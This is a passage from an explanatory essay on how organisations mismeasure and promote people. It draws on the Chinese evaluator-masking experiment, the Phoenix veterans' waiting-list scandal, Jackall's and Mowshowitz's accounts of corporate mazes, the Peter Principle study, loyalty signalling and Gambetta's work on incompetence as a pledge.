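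The graduates also changed what they worked on. When they knew that a supervisor was the evaluator, they reported that he had assigned about 3 percentage points more of their tasks, and were 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from him. They also reported improving more in the areas he cared about. None of this appeared in the masked scheme. The effects are modest and self-reported, and the three results for the revealed scheme are together only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The supervisors' answers showed no sign that evaluators had assigned more work, which suggests that the graduates were changing their priorities.

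Uncertainty about the evaluator improved performance on most of the available measures:

| Outcome | Effect of masking the evaluator |
| --- | --- |
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who was not the evaluator (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1–7) | +0.05, not significant |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent post | +3.5 percentage points |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan, or 2.3% |

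The rise in colleagues' ratings is also about 0.24 standard deviations, similar to the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues might think better of someone who flatters the boss less, so pay is a useful check, because basic pay was fixed and bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime. Among the 193 nurses in the pay data, pay was 116 yuan a month higher in the masked scheme, worth nearly six extra night shifts, although with so few nurses the difference narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

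The evidence on flattery is weaker. Under the masked scheme, graduates were 3 percentage points less likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, and slightly more likely to believe that hard work pays off. In a 2021 draft, de Janvry and colleagues took such answers as evidence that personal favours and flattery were common. In the published version, they called the evidence suggestive and took no strong position. This matters because, in their model, a task for one supervisor is worth as much to the organisation as a task for both. Masking can then improve total performance only by reducing flattery, which they could not observe. The shared tasks may have been worth more, which would also explain the improvement.

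The results for home counties do suggest that graduates influenced their evaluators. In the revealed scheme, evaluators gave graduates from their own county 0.19 points more than other graduates. Evaluators in the masked scheme could also have favoured graduates from their own county, but they did not. The favouritism seems to have depended on graduates knowing whom to cultivate.

About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or a supervisor had changed jobs, but masking did not affect the drop-out rate. A third of the supervisors in the revealed scheme said they had found out whether they were the evaluator, and the gap in ratings was almost the same among those who had not found out.

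The experiment is strong evidence that junior staff direct their effort towards a known evaluator when a permanent job is at stake. It is less clear how much masking would help elsewhere, because most employees have only one boss, whose role as evaluator can't be hidden. De Janvry and colleagues note that if one supervisor is better at judging the work, an organisation may do better to choose that one openly. The study covers only staff and their immediate supervisors, over less than a year, so it doesn't measure what happens to an assessment as it passes through several more levels, or whether staff would eventually learn to court both supervisors.

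### The veterans' waiting lists

A false number can pass up a hierarchy unchanged. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, investigated the department's health system in Phoenix, Arizona. The department aimed to see new patients within 14 days, and Phoenix managers had cited their waiting times in appraisals that could affect awards and pay rises.

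The inspectors calculated how long a sample of 226 veterans had waited for a first primary-care appointment. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43% waiting more than 14 days. The inspectors found an average of 115 days, with about 84% waiting more than 14. They also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list.

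One simple way to report a short wait was to misstate the date the patient wanted, because the software measured the delay from that date. A scheduler could find the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, get the patient to accept it, and enter its date as the one the patient had wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. In a national audit the same year, 13% of scheduling staff said that someone had instructed them to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The audit also concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable given the growing demand, so an honest manager would have had to report failure.

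The inspectors later reviewed the records of more than 3,400 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

Filtering explains only part of this, because the department's leaders had known for years that staff were gaming waiting times and went on using the figures. In April 2010 a senior official at headquarters had sent regional directors a memo describing scheduling tricks of this kind, and the inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005.

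## How promotion selects managers who serve the measure

Managers in the Phoenix veterans' health system could cite their waiting times when superiors appraised them, so an honest manager looked worse than a colleague who adjusted the dates. An organisation that promotes people on such figures will gradually fill its upper levels with people who scored well on them. Whether they are also good at the work depends on what other evidence their superiors had when promoting them.

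### Jackall's managers

In the 1980s, the sociologist Robert Jackall did fieldwork among managers in large American companies to study how they rise. *Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall, 2009) lists his main sites as a large chemical company, a large textile company and a large public relations firm. He also gathered some material at another 36 corporations that ultimately refused him full access, and made detailed case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 companies and government bodies.

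Robert Jackall found that hard work, talent and experience did not necessarily bring success. Success depended on how superiors and peers interpreted a manager's performance, which nobody could be sure of in advance. His book on the study, *Moral mazes* (1988), describes managers who believe that "interpretations of performance, not necessarily performance itself, decide one's fate".

In one case from the book, a manufacturing process that had worked on an experimental scale failed in practice and lost about $50 million. The researchers said their idea was sound and the engineers had carried it out badly, while the engineers said the research had obviously been ill-conceived. A superior who had not followed the work closely could do little more than decide whom to believe.

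Superiors tended to claim credit for their subordinates' work and leave the details to them. A boss might ask a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then respond to each report by saying he could do better, until the subordinate arrived at the solution the boss had wanted all along. This made the subordinate work out every detail and let the boss avoid learning the unpleasant ones.

The person who held the job when the trouble appeared usually got the blame. In an extract on alper's blog, *Moral Mazes by Robert Jackall*, Jackall quotes a lawyer who said his company had no system for tracing a problem to the person who caused it. If that person had changed jobs by the time the problem came to light, his successor would have to deal with it. The lawyer said that those at the top "outrun their mistakes", always moving on before trouble could reach them.

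Suppose a plant manager raises each year's profit by skipping maintenance, and the neglected machinery has a 15% chance of breaking down each year. A manager who moves on after two years has a 72% chance of leaving before anything breaks, but one who stays for ten years has only a 20% chance. The higher profits may also help the manager get the next job sooner. Unlike a used-car seller who gives a warranty and has to pay for repairs, a manager who is promoted quickly can leave them to someone else.

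Personal ties also mattered. In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), Jackall describes groups of managers who had come up through the same divisions and shared a view of what the company should become. When a member of one group won control, he almost always gave posts to its other members because he felt comfortable with them. Managers from rival groups were expendable, especially during cutbacks.

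Fieldwork of this kind can show how a company works, but not how many companies work that way. Three main sites is a small sample, and whistleblowers come from places where something has gone wrong. The 36 refusals could bias the picture in either direction, since the companies that refused may have had more to hide, or may have been busy and well run and seen no reason to admit a sociologist.

The study is also about forty years old, and nearly all the managers above a certain level were men. Jackall says in the interview that he has not done extensive fieldwork in the flatter, decentralised companies that became fashionable later. He suspects from conversations with people who work in them that personal ties may matter even more there, but he calls this a question for research.

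### The arithmetic of repeated promotion

A small advantage in winning promotions can make the top of a hierarchy very different from the bottom, even if nobody's character changes on the way up. Suppose a firm has 1,000 junior managers, and 100 of them put their own advancement first, which makes them twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. If the firm promotes 20% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900, the next level will have 20 managers who put advancement first and 90 who do not. The share who put advancement first will have risen from 10% to 18%.

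Each further promotion doubles the ratio between the two groups again. The ratio begins at 1 to 9, reaches 8 to 9 after three promotions and 32 to 9 after five. The shares are then 47% and 78%. For any advantage r, the share after n promotions is

rⁿ / (rⁿ + 9).

| Advantage at each promotion, r | Share after 1 promotion | After 3 | After 5 | After 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 12% | 16% | 22% | 32% |
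| 1.5 | 14% | 27% | 46% | 74% |
| 2 | 18% | 47% | 78% | 97% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 96% | 99.9% |

A 20% advantage would be hard to notice in any single promotion, but it more than doubles the share after five. The result is very sensitive to r, and we have no measured value for r here, so the 78% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real company.

The calculation treats people's priorities as fixed, but Jackall's interview suggests that they change. He describes ambitious people who study what their organisation rewards and remake themselves to fit. Others drop out or settle for a role that does not demand this. If a tenth of the managers who had not put advancement first began to do so after each promotion, the share who put it first would be 68% after three promotions and 92% after five.

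The advantage may also vary. It is probably small where superiors can count what a person produces and larger where they have to rely on impressions, which would make early promotions fairer than later ones.

The formula also leaves out outside correction, which can make a big difference. Suppose an independent auditor checks candidates' past results before one of the five promotions, making those who put advancement first half as likely as the others to win it. Their share at the top falls from 78% to 47%, the same as after three promotions without an audit.

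Hiring from outside could help too. If outsiders filled half the posts at every level and only 10% of them put advancement first, the share after five promotions would be about 23%. However, firms usually recruit senior managers who have already been promoted several times in another hierarchy.

Promotion selects for ability in the same way. Suppose 10% of the junior managers are exceptionally able, and that ability also doubles their chances of each promotion but is unrelated to how much they care about advancement. After five promotions, 78% of those left are exceptionally able, and about 61% are both able and keen on advancement. Ambitious people at the top can therefore be very good at their jobs. Putting advancement first also does little harm where doing the job well is the only way to advance.

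### When everyone seems equally able

Ability gives no advantage if superiors cannot see who has more of it. In *Mazes Sequence Summary*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that middle managers in large corporations are roughly in this position. He calls such an organisation a *maze*. His book-length series of posts, the *Immoral Mazes* sequence, tries to explain why the managers in Jackall's book live as they do.

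Mowshowitz writes that past a certain level, people assumed all managers were equally good at getting things done, and there were too few promotions for the managers who wanted them. When nobody can win promotion by being better at the job, it goes to whoever puts the most effort into competing for it. Jackall likewise found that credit and blame seemed most arbitrary near the top, among people of proven and fairly equal ability. We should expect some of this after any strict selection, as in the hiring model.

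Under perfect competition, firms compete until they make no more profit than they could earn elsewhere. They do no worse, because a firm that is losing money can leave the market. A middle manager who quits, however, loses connections, status and much knowledge that is useful only inside the company. Mowshowitz calls competition "super-perfect" when leaving means losses like these, and argues that the competitors then keep going even while they lose.

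Suppose ten managers compete for one promotion that each values at 100. If all have an equal chance, competing is worth 10 to each of them. If they could leave freely, they would not put in effort they counted as a loss of more than 10. But if leaving would make each of them 15 worse off, they would stay even if the contest demanded effort they counted as a loss of 25, because their expected loss from staying would also be 15. Nine of the ten would get no promotion for that effort, and the company would gain from it only if it went into useful work.

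Mowshowitz also explains why a manager cannot quietly opt out and keep the job. Promotion takes allies, and someone who might put family, religion or a hobby ahead of the contest is a poor ally because they are more likely to lose it. Ambitious colleagues therefore withdraw their support, and over time they come to treat devotion to the contest as a virtue and reward it in others. So the promotion advantage r grows as more of the people who decide promotions are themselves devoted to the contest.

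He concludes that an organisation that has become a maze tends to keep getting worse until it decays and a new one replaces it. He thinks this cycle is slowing because governments and others now protect large organisations from failure, and that mazes have spread through society as a result.

Mowshowitz takes most of his evidence about what managers do from Jackall, so his account explains Jackall's findings but doesn't independently support them. The explanation also depends on several conditions holding at once. The contest for promotion would be considerably weaker in a fast-growing company, where promotions are less scarce, or among managers who can easily leave because other employers want their skills. The wider claims about society would need a different kind of evidence, such as figures on whether large organisations fail more often than they used to.

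### Managers out of touch with the work

Raymond Arnold makes a narrower claim, about layers of management, in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks Mowshowitz's account contains several hypotheses and makes more assumptions than it needs. He sets aside super-perfect competition, the damage to managers' own lives and the use of ambiguous motives to test loyalty.

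In a company that consists of a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets, the worker can see whether the widgets get made and the chief executive can see whether customers buy them. A middle manager between them can see neither directly, but still talks to the two people who can. With three layers of middle managers, those in the central layer talk only to other middle managers, and they use reports to judge others and are judged by reports themselves.

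Few managers are in this position. The company of 16,807 workers, with seven people under each manager, has 2,800 middle managers in four layers. Only the 392 in the two inner layers, or 14%, never deal directly with either the workers or the chief executive. But anyone who climbs from the lowest layer to the highest has to pass through both inner layers and be promoted in each by people who cannot see the work.

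Arnold also claims that the problem grows with each generation of hiring. The first managers judge work by visible signs of progress because they have nothing better to go by. The people they promote and hire have learned that work has to look valuable, and some begin to confuse looking valuable with being valuable. A third generation pretends to do work that looks valuable. By the fourth, hardly anyone thinks of it as pretending, and senior managers trade favours and loyalty, using presentations of results as tokens in these exchanges. The company still produces useful things out of inertia, but it is much harder to direct.

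He calls the process recursive because the managers who care most about advancement win promotion, then decide who else advances, and tend to choose people like themselves. Each generation would increase their advantage, r, and move the company down a row in the table. If r rose from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3, the share of such managers after five promotions would rise from 46% to 78% and then to 96%.

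Arnold says readers can accept or reject each generation separately, and that real companies do not pass through them in neat stages. He thinks all four probably occur at least sometimes. He worries most about organisations such as charities and AI safety groups, whose results are harder to observe than whether a widget works.

His evidence is anecdotal and supports some parts of the hypothesis better than others. In a company of about 500 people, a friend of his had a new manager who distorted the team's figures and sometimes lied about them. The friend waited months before she told the previous manager, who now ranked higher, and he was too busy to act. This shows that a hierarchy may be slow to correct a deceptive manager, but not that deception helped this one get promoted.

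In another anecdote, Arnold was building software at Spotify to give new employees the right permissions when he found that another office was building an overlapping tool. Each team looked more important if its own project grew, and Arnold noticed how easily he found reasons to keep his own. He recalls that both teams probably went on for another year and that neither tool was ever quite finished. Nobody in this story lied or was a middle manager, so it is better evidence that incentives distort ordinary people's judgement than that promotion selects unusual people.

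A former middle manager at Google describes the selection more directly in a comment on the same post. Coaching your staff makes the organisation more productive, the commenter writes, but it does not advance your career, because nobody above you can tell that you caused the improvement, and your staff are too junior for their word to count. To advance, you have to spend the time on activities that senior people notice. Teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model face the same kind of choice between teaching basic skills and higher-order thinking, but for pay rather than promotion. A manager who chose coaching would be less likely to have a say in later promotions.

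Any one of the accounts by Jackall, Mowshowitz and Arnold could therefore be wrong without the others being wrong. Jackall could be right about his three firms even if most firms are different. Mowshowitz would be wrong if managers could leave easily or if superiors could tell them apart by skill, but neither finding would refute Arnold. Arnold's hypothesis would be weakened if companies with many layers promoted people on the same grounds as companies of similar size with few layers.

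### The best salesperson as manager

A firm can also promote the wrong people without any deception or office politics. In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed the *Peter Principle*, which is that employees rise to their level of incompetence. A firm keeps promoting people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they do badly, and then leaves them in it.

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested a milder version of the principle, that firms promote people who excel in their present job over people who would make better managers. The data came from a company whose software calculates the pay of sales staff, and covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011. Of these workers, 1,553 became managers.

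A salesperson finds customers and closes deals, whereas a sales manager coaches staff, sets quotas and assigns territories. Benson and colleagues measured a manager's quality by comparing how much the same subordinates sold under that manager and under others, after allowing for conditions in the firm that month. Inheriting a strong team therefore did not raise a manager's score.

Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues was associated with a 32% higher chance of promotion. Among those promoted, however, doubling a manager's earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales. For a typical team of five, the loss is almost a third of one worker's output. The evidence for this fall is not overwhelming, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The evidence is slightly stronger, and significant at the 5% level, for managers who took over a team they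 had not belonged to.

The negative relation would not by itself prove that firms had chosen badly. Even a firm that cared only about finding good managers might promote a mediocre salesperson who had shown outstanding leadership, so the mediocre sellers it promoted would be better leaders than the star sellers it promoted. Nobody can observe how the mediocre sellers it passed over would have done as managers.

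Benson and colleagues looked at borderline candidates, who were promoted in a month when their firm promoted many people but would have missed out in a month with fewer promotions. A firm that wanted only good managers would apply the same standard to all of them, whatever they had sold. But those with high sales turned out to be worse managers than those with low sales, so firms were applying a lower standard to their best salespeople.

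Luck is another possible explanation, but it would not by itself turn a positive link between sales and performance as a manager into a negative one. A worker whose sales were partly due to luck will probably do less well afterwards, in any job. If good sellers also tended to make good managers, this would only weaken the link.

The researchers estimated how each worker would have done as a manager. Subordinates' sales would have been about 12% higher, on average, under the colleagues whom firms passed over than under the people they promoted, and about 30% higher under the best candidate in each team. On these estimates, choosing at random would have given firms slightly better managers.

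(The 2018 working paper by Benson and colleagues covered 214 firms and gave noticeably different estimates, 14.3% for the higher chance of promotion and 7.5% for the fall in subordinates' sales. The published version has the smaller sample. Both versions put the cost of the policy at about 30%.)

A firm that switched to the best potential managers would probably not gain the full 30%, because the hope of promotion makes people work. In the data, some workers saw a teammate with lower sales get the promotion. A year later they were 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm than workers with similar sales who had not outsold the person promoted. Those who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered.

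Firms also seemed to understand the trade-off. They gave sales less weight in promotions where managers ran larger teams, and where commissions and bonuses already gave people a strong reason to sell. Benson and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that firms make mistakes. The policy would make sense if the incentives and other benefits were worth at least 30%, but the researchers could not measure whether they were.

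None of this shows that firms promote deceivers. Sales are comparatively hard to game, and most of these workers presumably earned their promotions honestly. Sales were a good measure of the job they already had, but a poor guide to how well they would manage. The study also covers only the step from selling to managing salespeople, whereas Jackall was describing higher levels, where superiors have no figure as clear as sales to judge by.

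Promoting people on their sales may even protect a firm from office politics. Assessing leadership potential is subjective, so candidates can lobby the assessor, as the Chinese graduates apparently did when they knew which supervisor would evaluate them. Benson and colleagues cite economists who argue that firms commit to objective figures partly to prevent lobbying and favouritism. On that view, firms accept some bad managers in exchange for less politics.

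The researchers found that workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to be better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them. If firms based promotion on this measure, it might not predict good management for long, because workers might well raise it by adding colleagues to deals who had played no part in them.

The data also bear on Mowshowitz's idea that managers seem equally skilled. A worker sold about 2.3 times as much under a manager at the 75th percentile as under the median manager, and about half as much under one at the 25th percentile. Noise exaggerates these differences, but they would have to be mostly noise for the managers to be equally skilled. If middle managers elsewhere differ as much, Mowshowitz's contest arises because their superiors fail to measure real differences in skill.

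### How common are mazes?

Managers disagree about whether this resembles places they have worked. One commenter on Arnold's post describes about ten years at a company that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 people. The commenter says managers there mostly acted reasonably, because they were reasonable people and playing politics was too much work. They sometimes failed the business, usually because helping it would have meant a personal sacrifice. Arnold asked whether this matched either the drift in measures or the rise of unscrupulous people, and the commenter said neither really fitted.

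A software engineer at Google also disagreed with Arnold, writing that ratings and promotions there rewarded valuable work because managers worked constantly to keep the two aligned. This conflicts with the account of the former Google manager who found that coaching was not rewarded. Both may be right, since Google has many divisions and years of history. Arnold suggests in a reply that parts of a large company may differ in how maze-like they are, and people who have worked in big technology firms often describe such variation. An employee's choice of division may therefore matter more than their choice of company.

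It is hard to know how much weight these reports deserve. People who have suffered from bad management are probably overrepresented among those who read and comment on an essay about it, which makes the favourable reports more striking. But employees who cannot stand a division tend to leave it, so those who remain will give a kinder account. A survey of the company's current managers would have missed one commenter who liked hands-on work and did not want to manage, worked less hard for fear of being promoted too soon, and finally quit.

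Another commenter asked why, if large companies are so dysfunctional, their laptops, phones and medicines keep getting better. Mowshowitz's answer is that decaying organisations give way to new ones, but many of these products come from companies that have been large for decades. Arnold conceded that the theory might be false, but offered several ways to save it. Extra staff may contribute less as a company grows but still be useful, and new ideas may come from small firms that large ones later buy, or from research departments sheltered from the rest of the company.

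These replies are plausible, but together they would let the theory fit almost any rate of progress. Arnold proposed a test that the theory could fail, which is to find the most highly rated products and check the size of the companies that make them. He expected the test to be tricky to define and to need allowances for other differences between companies.

He also calls his arguments for the main hypothesis "pretty abstract and handwavy" and thinks it fair to ask how reliably the problems arise and how strong the effect is. He has measured neither. He still considers the hypothesis serious enough that growing organisations should think hard before adding layers. That is reasonable for a founder, since adding a layer is easier than removing one.

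A better estimate would need records of who won promotion at several levels of many organisations, like those Benson and colleagues had for a single step. It would also need a measure of each candidate's results that the candidate could not influence. Customers' orders provide one for salespeople, but for a manager three levels further up, the only record of performance is often other managers' opinions.

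## When proving loyalty requires doing harm

Managers who have little but one another's opinions to go by also have to judge which colleagues they can rely on. Hard-to-fake behaviour can help them, just as a degree can help an employer judge applicants. But Spence's condition only requires that a signal be easier to send for people who have the quality it indicates. That quality may be bad, such as not caring what happens to anyone outside the company.

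Zvi Mowshowitz (2020), in *Motive Ambiguity*, argues that people sometimes prove their loyalty by choosing the worse of two options because it is worse. In one of his examples, a middle manager must choose how to increase a factory's widget output. One policy neglects maintenance and will probably poison the water supply eventually, and another prevents this. If the safe policy costs more, the manager faces an ordinary trade-off, but Mowshowitz is interested in the case where it costs no more. Choosing it may then reflect concern for the water. Superiors who want someone to make the quarterly figures look good, and to ignore long-term problems and harm to other people, may see that concern as a warning, so the manager picks the neglectful policy.

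An action that is good on its merits is weak evidence of loyalty because people have other reasons to do it. A politician who backs a useful bill may want to help the public rather than please his party. He would have fewer other reasons to back a useless one. Mowshowitz adds that the pressure to do harm only affects people whom others might suspect of caring about the harm. A manager known to be indifferent to pollution can leave a river clean without appearing disloyal.

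### The river in numbers

Suppose that both policies earn the same profit, and that superiors promote only managers they believe to be indifferent to the river. Guilt over polluting it lowers a conscientious manager's payoff by 3, while an indifferent manager feels none. The company has ten such managers, each with a factory on a different river, and five of them are conscientious.

| | Promotion worth 2 | Promotion worth 5 |
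| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain to an indifferent manager from polluting | 2 | 5 |
| Gain to a conscientious manager from polluting | −1 | 2 |
| Who pollutes | Only the indifferent | Everyone |
| What superiors learn | Who is indifferent | Nothing about who is indifferent |
| Rivers polluted | 5 | 10 |

When promotion is worth 2, pollution separates the two groups, so superiors can promote the people they want. When it is worth 5, both groups pollute, so superiors can no longer tell them apart, and the damage doubles. The pollution would probably continue, because a manager who kept the river clean would be the only one who looked conscientious. That manager would avoid a cost of 3 but lose a promotion worth 5.

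Superiors could separate the groups again by expecting a worse act, such as one that costs a conscientious manager 6. Unlike able applicants who have to get a second degree, the managers whom superiors want to promote have no reason to object, because the act costs them nothing however bad it is.

Some signals are unpleasant for the person who sends them. Mowshowitz describes someone who takes their spouse to a restaurant that only the spouse likes, to show that the evening is for the spouse's sake. The signaller has to sit through a dull meal, so they will do it only if the gesture is worth that much to them. Pollution harms people downstream, who have no part in the decision. Even if polluting a river does them 20 units of damage, a manager indifferent to that harm would do it for a promotion worth 0.1 units. Competition between companies would not prevent this, since polluting and not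 polluting are equally profitable.

### Doubts about how often it happens

*Motive Ambiguity* gives no documented case from a company, and several LessWrong reviewers doubted that such behaviour is common. One pointed out that a destructive act is itself ambiguous, since a manager who poisons a river may be showing loyalty or may not know how to run a factory without polluting. Superiors who suspect incompetence might promote someone else.

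The same reviewer argued that groups can forbid such tests, through contracts or informal norms, and that members have good reason to do so if the tests would harm them. This argument seems right for harm within the group but is less reassuring about harm to the river, because the members do not drink from it and the managers who would enforce the rule may be the ones setting the test.

The reviewer's main objection was that harm usually has a more ordinary explanation. People cause damage because they face real trade-offs, make mistakes, take risks that turn out badly or have different values. They may also present a blunder afterwards as a show of loyalty. We therefore need unusually good evidence to conclude that someone did harm to prove loyalty. The reviewer also considered the reply that people who do this would prepare a cover story that insiders know to be false. That could explain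 why outsiders rarely see clear cases, but it also makes the idea harder to test.

Another reader asked why superiors would want indifferent managers if they did not expect the interests of the river and the company to conflict later. If they do expect such conflicts, they could wait for one and watch what the manager does. A test that harms the river for no gain would still reveal something extra, because a manager who cares only slightly about the river might sacrifice it for a large saving but not for nothing. It isn't obvious that a company would often need to know this.

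This reader also suggested a less sinister reason for excluding people with outside commitments. Staff who may act on some other value are harder to predict, so coordinating with them takes more effort even when they don't harm the company's aims. This can put pressure on a conscientious manager even if nobody wants the river polluted. Other incentives favour protecting the river, since a manager may do so to attract friends or employers who value that sort of concern.

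Mowshowitz's start-up example looks especially doubtful. He imagines a founder who could produce the same steeply rising growth chart with either a good product or a shoddy one, at the same cost. The founder chooses the shoddy one to show investors that he cares only about the chart. A reviewer who knew this field better than the other fields in the post found the example unconvincing. It requires investors to know how good the software is, and to care more about the loyalty it signals than about whether the founder can build things. Investors who inspect the software might just as well decide against investing because the code is bad.

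### Rulers who prefer weak ministers

In a related problem, a dictator may have to choose between a competent minister and a loyal one. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. In their model, a competent minister is dangerous because he is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed.

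A simplified example shows why. Suppose conspirators approach a minister, and 30% of such plots are strong enough to succeed if he joins. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, joining a failed one costs him 10, and staying loyal is worth 0. A minister who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones expects to gain

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4

by joining, so he stays loyal. A minister who can tell them apart joins the strong ones, and the ruler falls in 30% of cases. The ruler could promise a reward for loyalty, but it would be worth something only if he survived to pay it. He may therefore prefer the less able minister and accept worse government.

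Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who has a job such as carrying out economic policy and who also chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. That choice depends partly on what the subordinate could get elsewhere. If a new ruler would keep an able minister but dismiss a less able one, the less able minister has more reason to defend the present ruler.

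In both models, the ruler gives up competence to get loyalty, and much of the resulting harm falls on the public. The minister's weakness makes betrayal less attractive whether or not he wants to be loyal, so unlike in the river example, he does not have to do anything destructive to prove himself. The models explain why a ruler might make this choice, but not how often rulers do. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), whose author co-wrote *Dictators and Their Viziers*, describes that paper's model as a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how something works but is often of little use for precise estimates.

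A company manager might likewise prefer a weak deputy who could not replace them, but the advantage is probably smaller in most firms. Managers usually have superiors who would notice if the department's results collapsed, and losing their job to a deputy does not usually put their life at risk.

### Incompetence as a pledge

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that people sometimes advertise their own incompetence to show that others can trust them. Crooked Timber's *Incompetence as a Signalling Device* (2009) quotes his account of the *baroni*, the senior professors who control many academic appointments in Italy. They trade favours that may not be repaid for years, so each has to trust the others to stay in the arrangement. According to Gambetta, the most powerful tend to be the least distinguished scholars, and they almost flaunt it. Their incompetence signals "I will not run away",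 since they have nowhere else to go.

This fits Spence's condition. A gifted scholar who neglects research gives up a possible career elsewhere, whereas someone with no gift for it gives up very little. The signal shows dependence on the other professors, which is useful to them but bad for the university. In an organisation of this kind, seeming incompetent to superiors may not count against a manager who polluted a river.

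Some readers of the Crooked Timber post asked whether Gambetta had evidence or only a neat story. Another objected that incompetence might tie a person to an institution but not to any particular patron, since an incompetent person could always find another patron if patrons valued incompetence so highly. Part of the answer may be that favours are hard to transfer. A professor whose colleagues owe them ten years of favours would have to start again with a new group.

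Gambetta later extended the idea to ordinary exchanges. *The LL game* (Gambetta and Origgi, 2012) describes people who promise each other high-quality work (H) but both deliver low quality (L), and prefer it that way. Each person's payoff is 3 for giving and receiving L, 2 for giving L and receiving H (the best outcome in the usual prisoner's dilemma), 1 for giving and receiving H, and 0 for giving H and receiving L. People rank the outcomes this way because receiving good work in return for bad is embarrassing, and because someone who delivers good work is free to complain.

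In their fictional example, a university in Milan offers a visiting lecturer €900 for 15 hours of teaching. It pays €600, months late, and the lecturer teaches only 10 hours. The hourly rate is still €60, so neither side has much to complain about, but the students lose five hours of teaching. A lecturer who insisted on teaching all 15 hours would make its failure to pay look worse, and the university might not invite that lecturer again.

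Gambetta and Origgi argue that people who want such partners will look for signs of low quality. The most believable signs come from those who cannot do better, because someone only pretending might return to good work. The arrangement also needs work whose quality can vary without anyone noticing immediately, such as a lecture, rather than a heating system, which has to heat the building.

The evidence for this is weak. Gambetta and Origgi each had more than 100 professional dealings with people and institutions in Italy, and they estimate that something went wrong 95% of the time. They consider the sample representative of the kind of people they dealt with, but they were counting from memory and were unhappy with how things went. The estimate also cannot show that anyone *preferred* low quality, since overworked or badly organised people would have missed the same deadlines. In one documented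 case, police recorded a professor of cardiology boasting that an appointments committee had rejected the best candidate. That candidate's citation score was nearly six times that of the next best, who got the job. This shows that the committee knowingly turned down a better scholar, but not why, and Gambetta and Origgi accept that much of the problem in Italian universities comes from corruption and nepotism.

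### Binding people by what they have done

A harmful act can bind people together even when it no longer shows who is indifferent. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. Managers who pollute a river with their superiors' knowledge also give those superiors something to use against them. Superiors might therefore still have a reason to require pollution when promotion is worth 5 and everyone pollutes.

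In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) tested part of this idea with 186 students in Bologna. Pairs decided whether to enter a joint venture. If either student stayed out, both received €4.50. If both entered, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the money. That player could share it, giving each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1.

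After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to take the money at least three times as "hawks" and the other 92 as "doves". In some later rounds, a player who learned that a partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on that partner. A known hawk who took the money could then end up with €4.50, less than the €6.50 from sharing.

When the experiment revealed everyone's label automatically, hawks cooperated with one another more if the penalty was available, though still much less than doves did. When players could choose whether to reveal their labels, pairs of hawks who both revealed theirs cooperated about as much as pairs of doves. But most hawks hid their labels, and they hid them more often when the penalty was available. The few who revealed them may have been unusually quick to understand the game, so their result does not show how hawks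 in general would behave.

The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people cooperate more when they can expose each other. Gambetta and Przepiorka did not test the version closest to the river example, in which people commit a misdeed to have something to share. They point out that the bond is strongest when the authorities punish offences reported to them but rarely discover any themselves. Regular testing of the river would weaken the bond, because a superior's silence would no longer protect the manager.

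### Evidence from companies

There is even less evidence for companies. Jackall's managers depended on how their superiors saw them, but a manager may also neglect a factory simply to raise this year's profit and move on before anything breaks. We can learn little about loyalty from a case of pollution unless we know that the cleaner policy would have been no worse for the manager and the company.

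A better test would compare managers whose superiors can see them make such a choice with managers whose superiors cannot. If Mowshowitz is right, the watched managers should choose the harmful policy more often, especially shortly before a promotion. Managers who pollute out of carelessness or to save money should do so about equally often in both groups. If superiors mostly value competence or a good reputation, the watched managers should choose the harmful policy less often.

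## Measures and audits designed to resist gaming

Weaker rewards reduce gaming, but they also reduce the real work the reward encouraged. One compromise is to pay people a bonus for reaching a standard and nothing extra for exceeding it. Manheim thinks salespeople on such a bonus are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers. But people may aim for the standard itself. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, so some crews may now work more than before.

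Another easy precaution is to imagine how people would game a measure before introducing it. A teacher who notices that curious pupils learn more might plan to give marks for asking questions, then realise that the class would ask pointless ones. Manheim warns against closing every loophole with another rule. A school that counts classroom hours discourages teachers from preparing lessons. If it also prescribes hours of preparation, teachers can no longer choose what would help their pupils most.

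### Keeping people uncertain about the measure

People find it hard to game a measure they do not know. The Texarkana contractors could teach the answers only because they knew what the test would ask. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham proposed that civil service examiners not reveal which parts of the syllabus they would test, so that candidates would have to study all of it.

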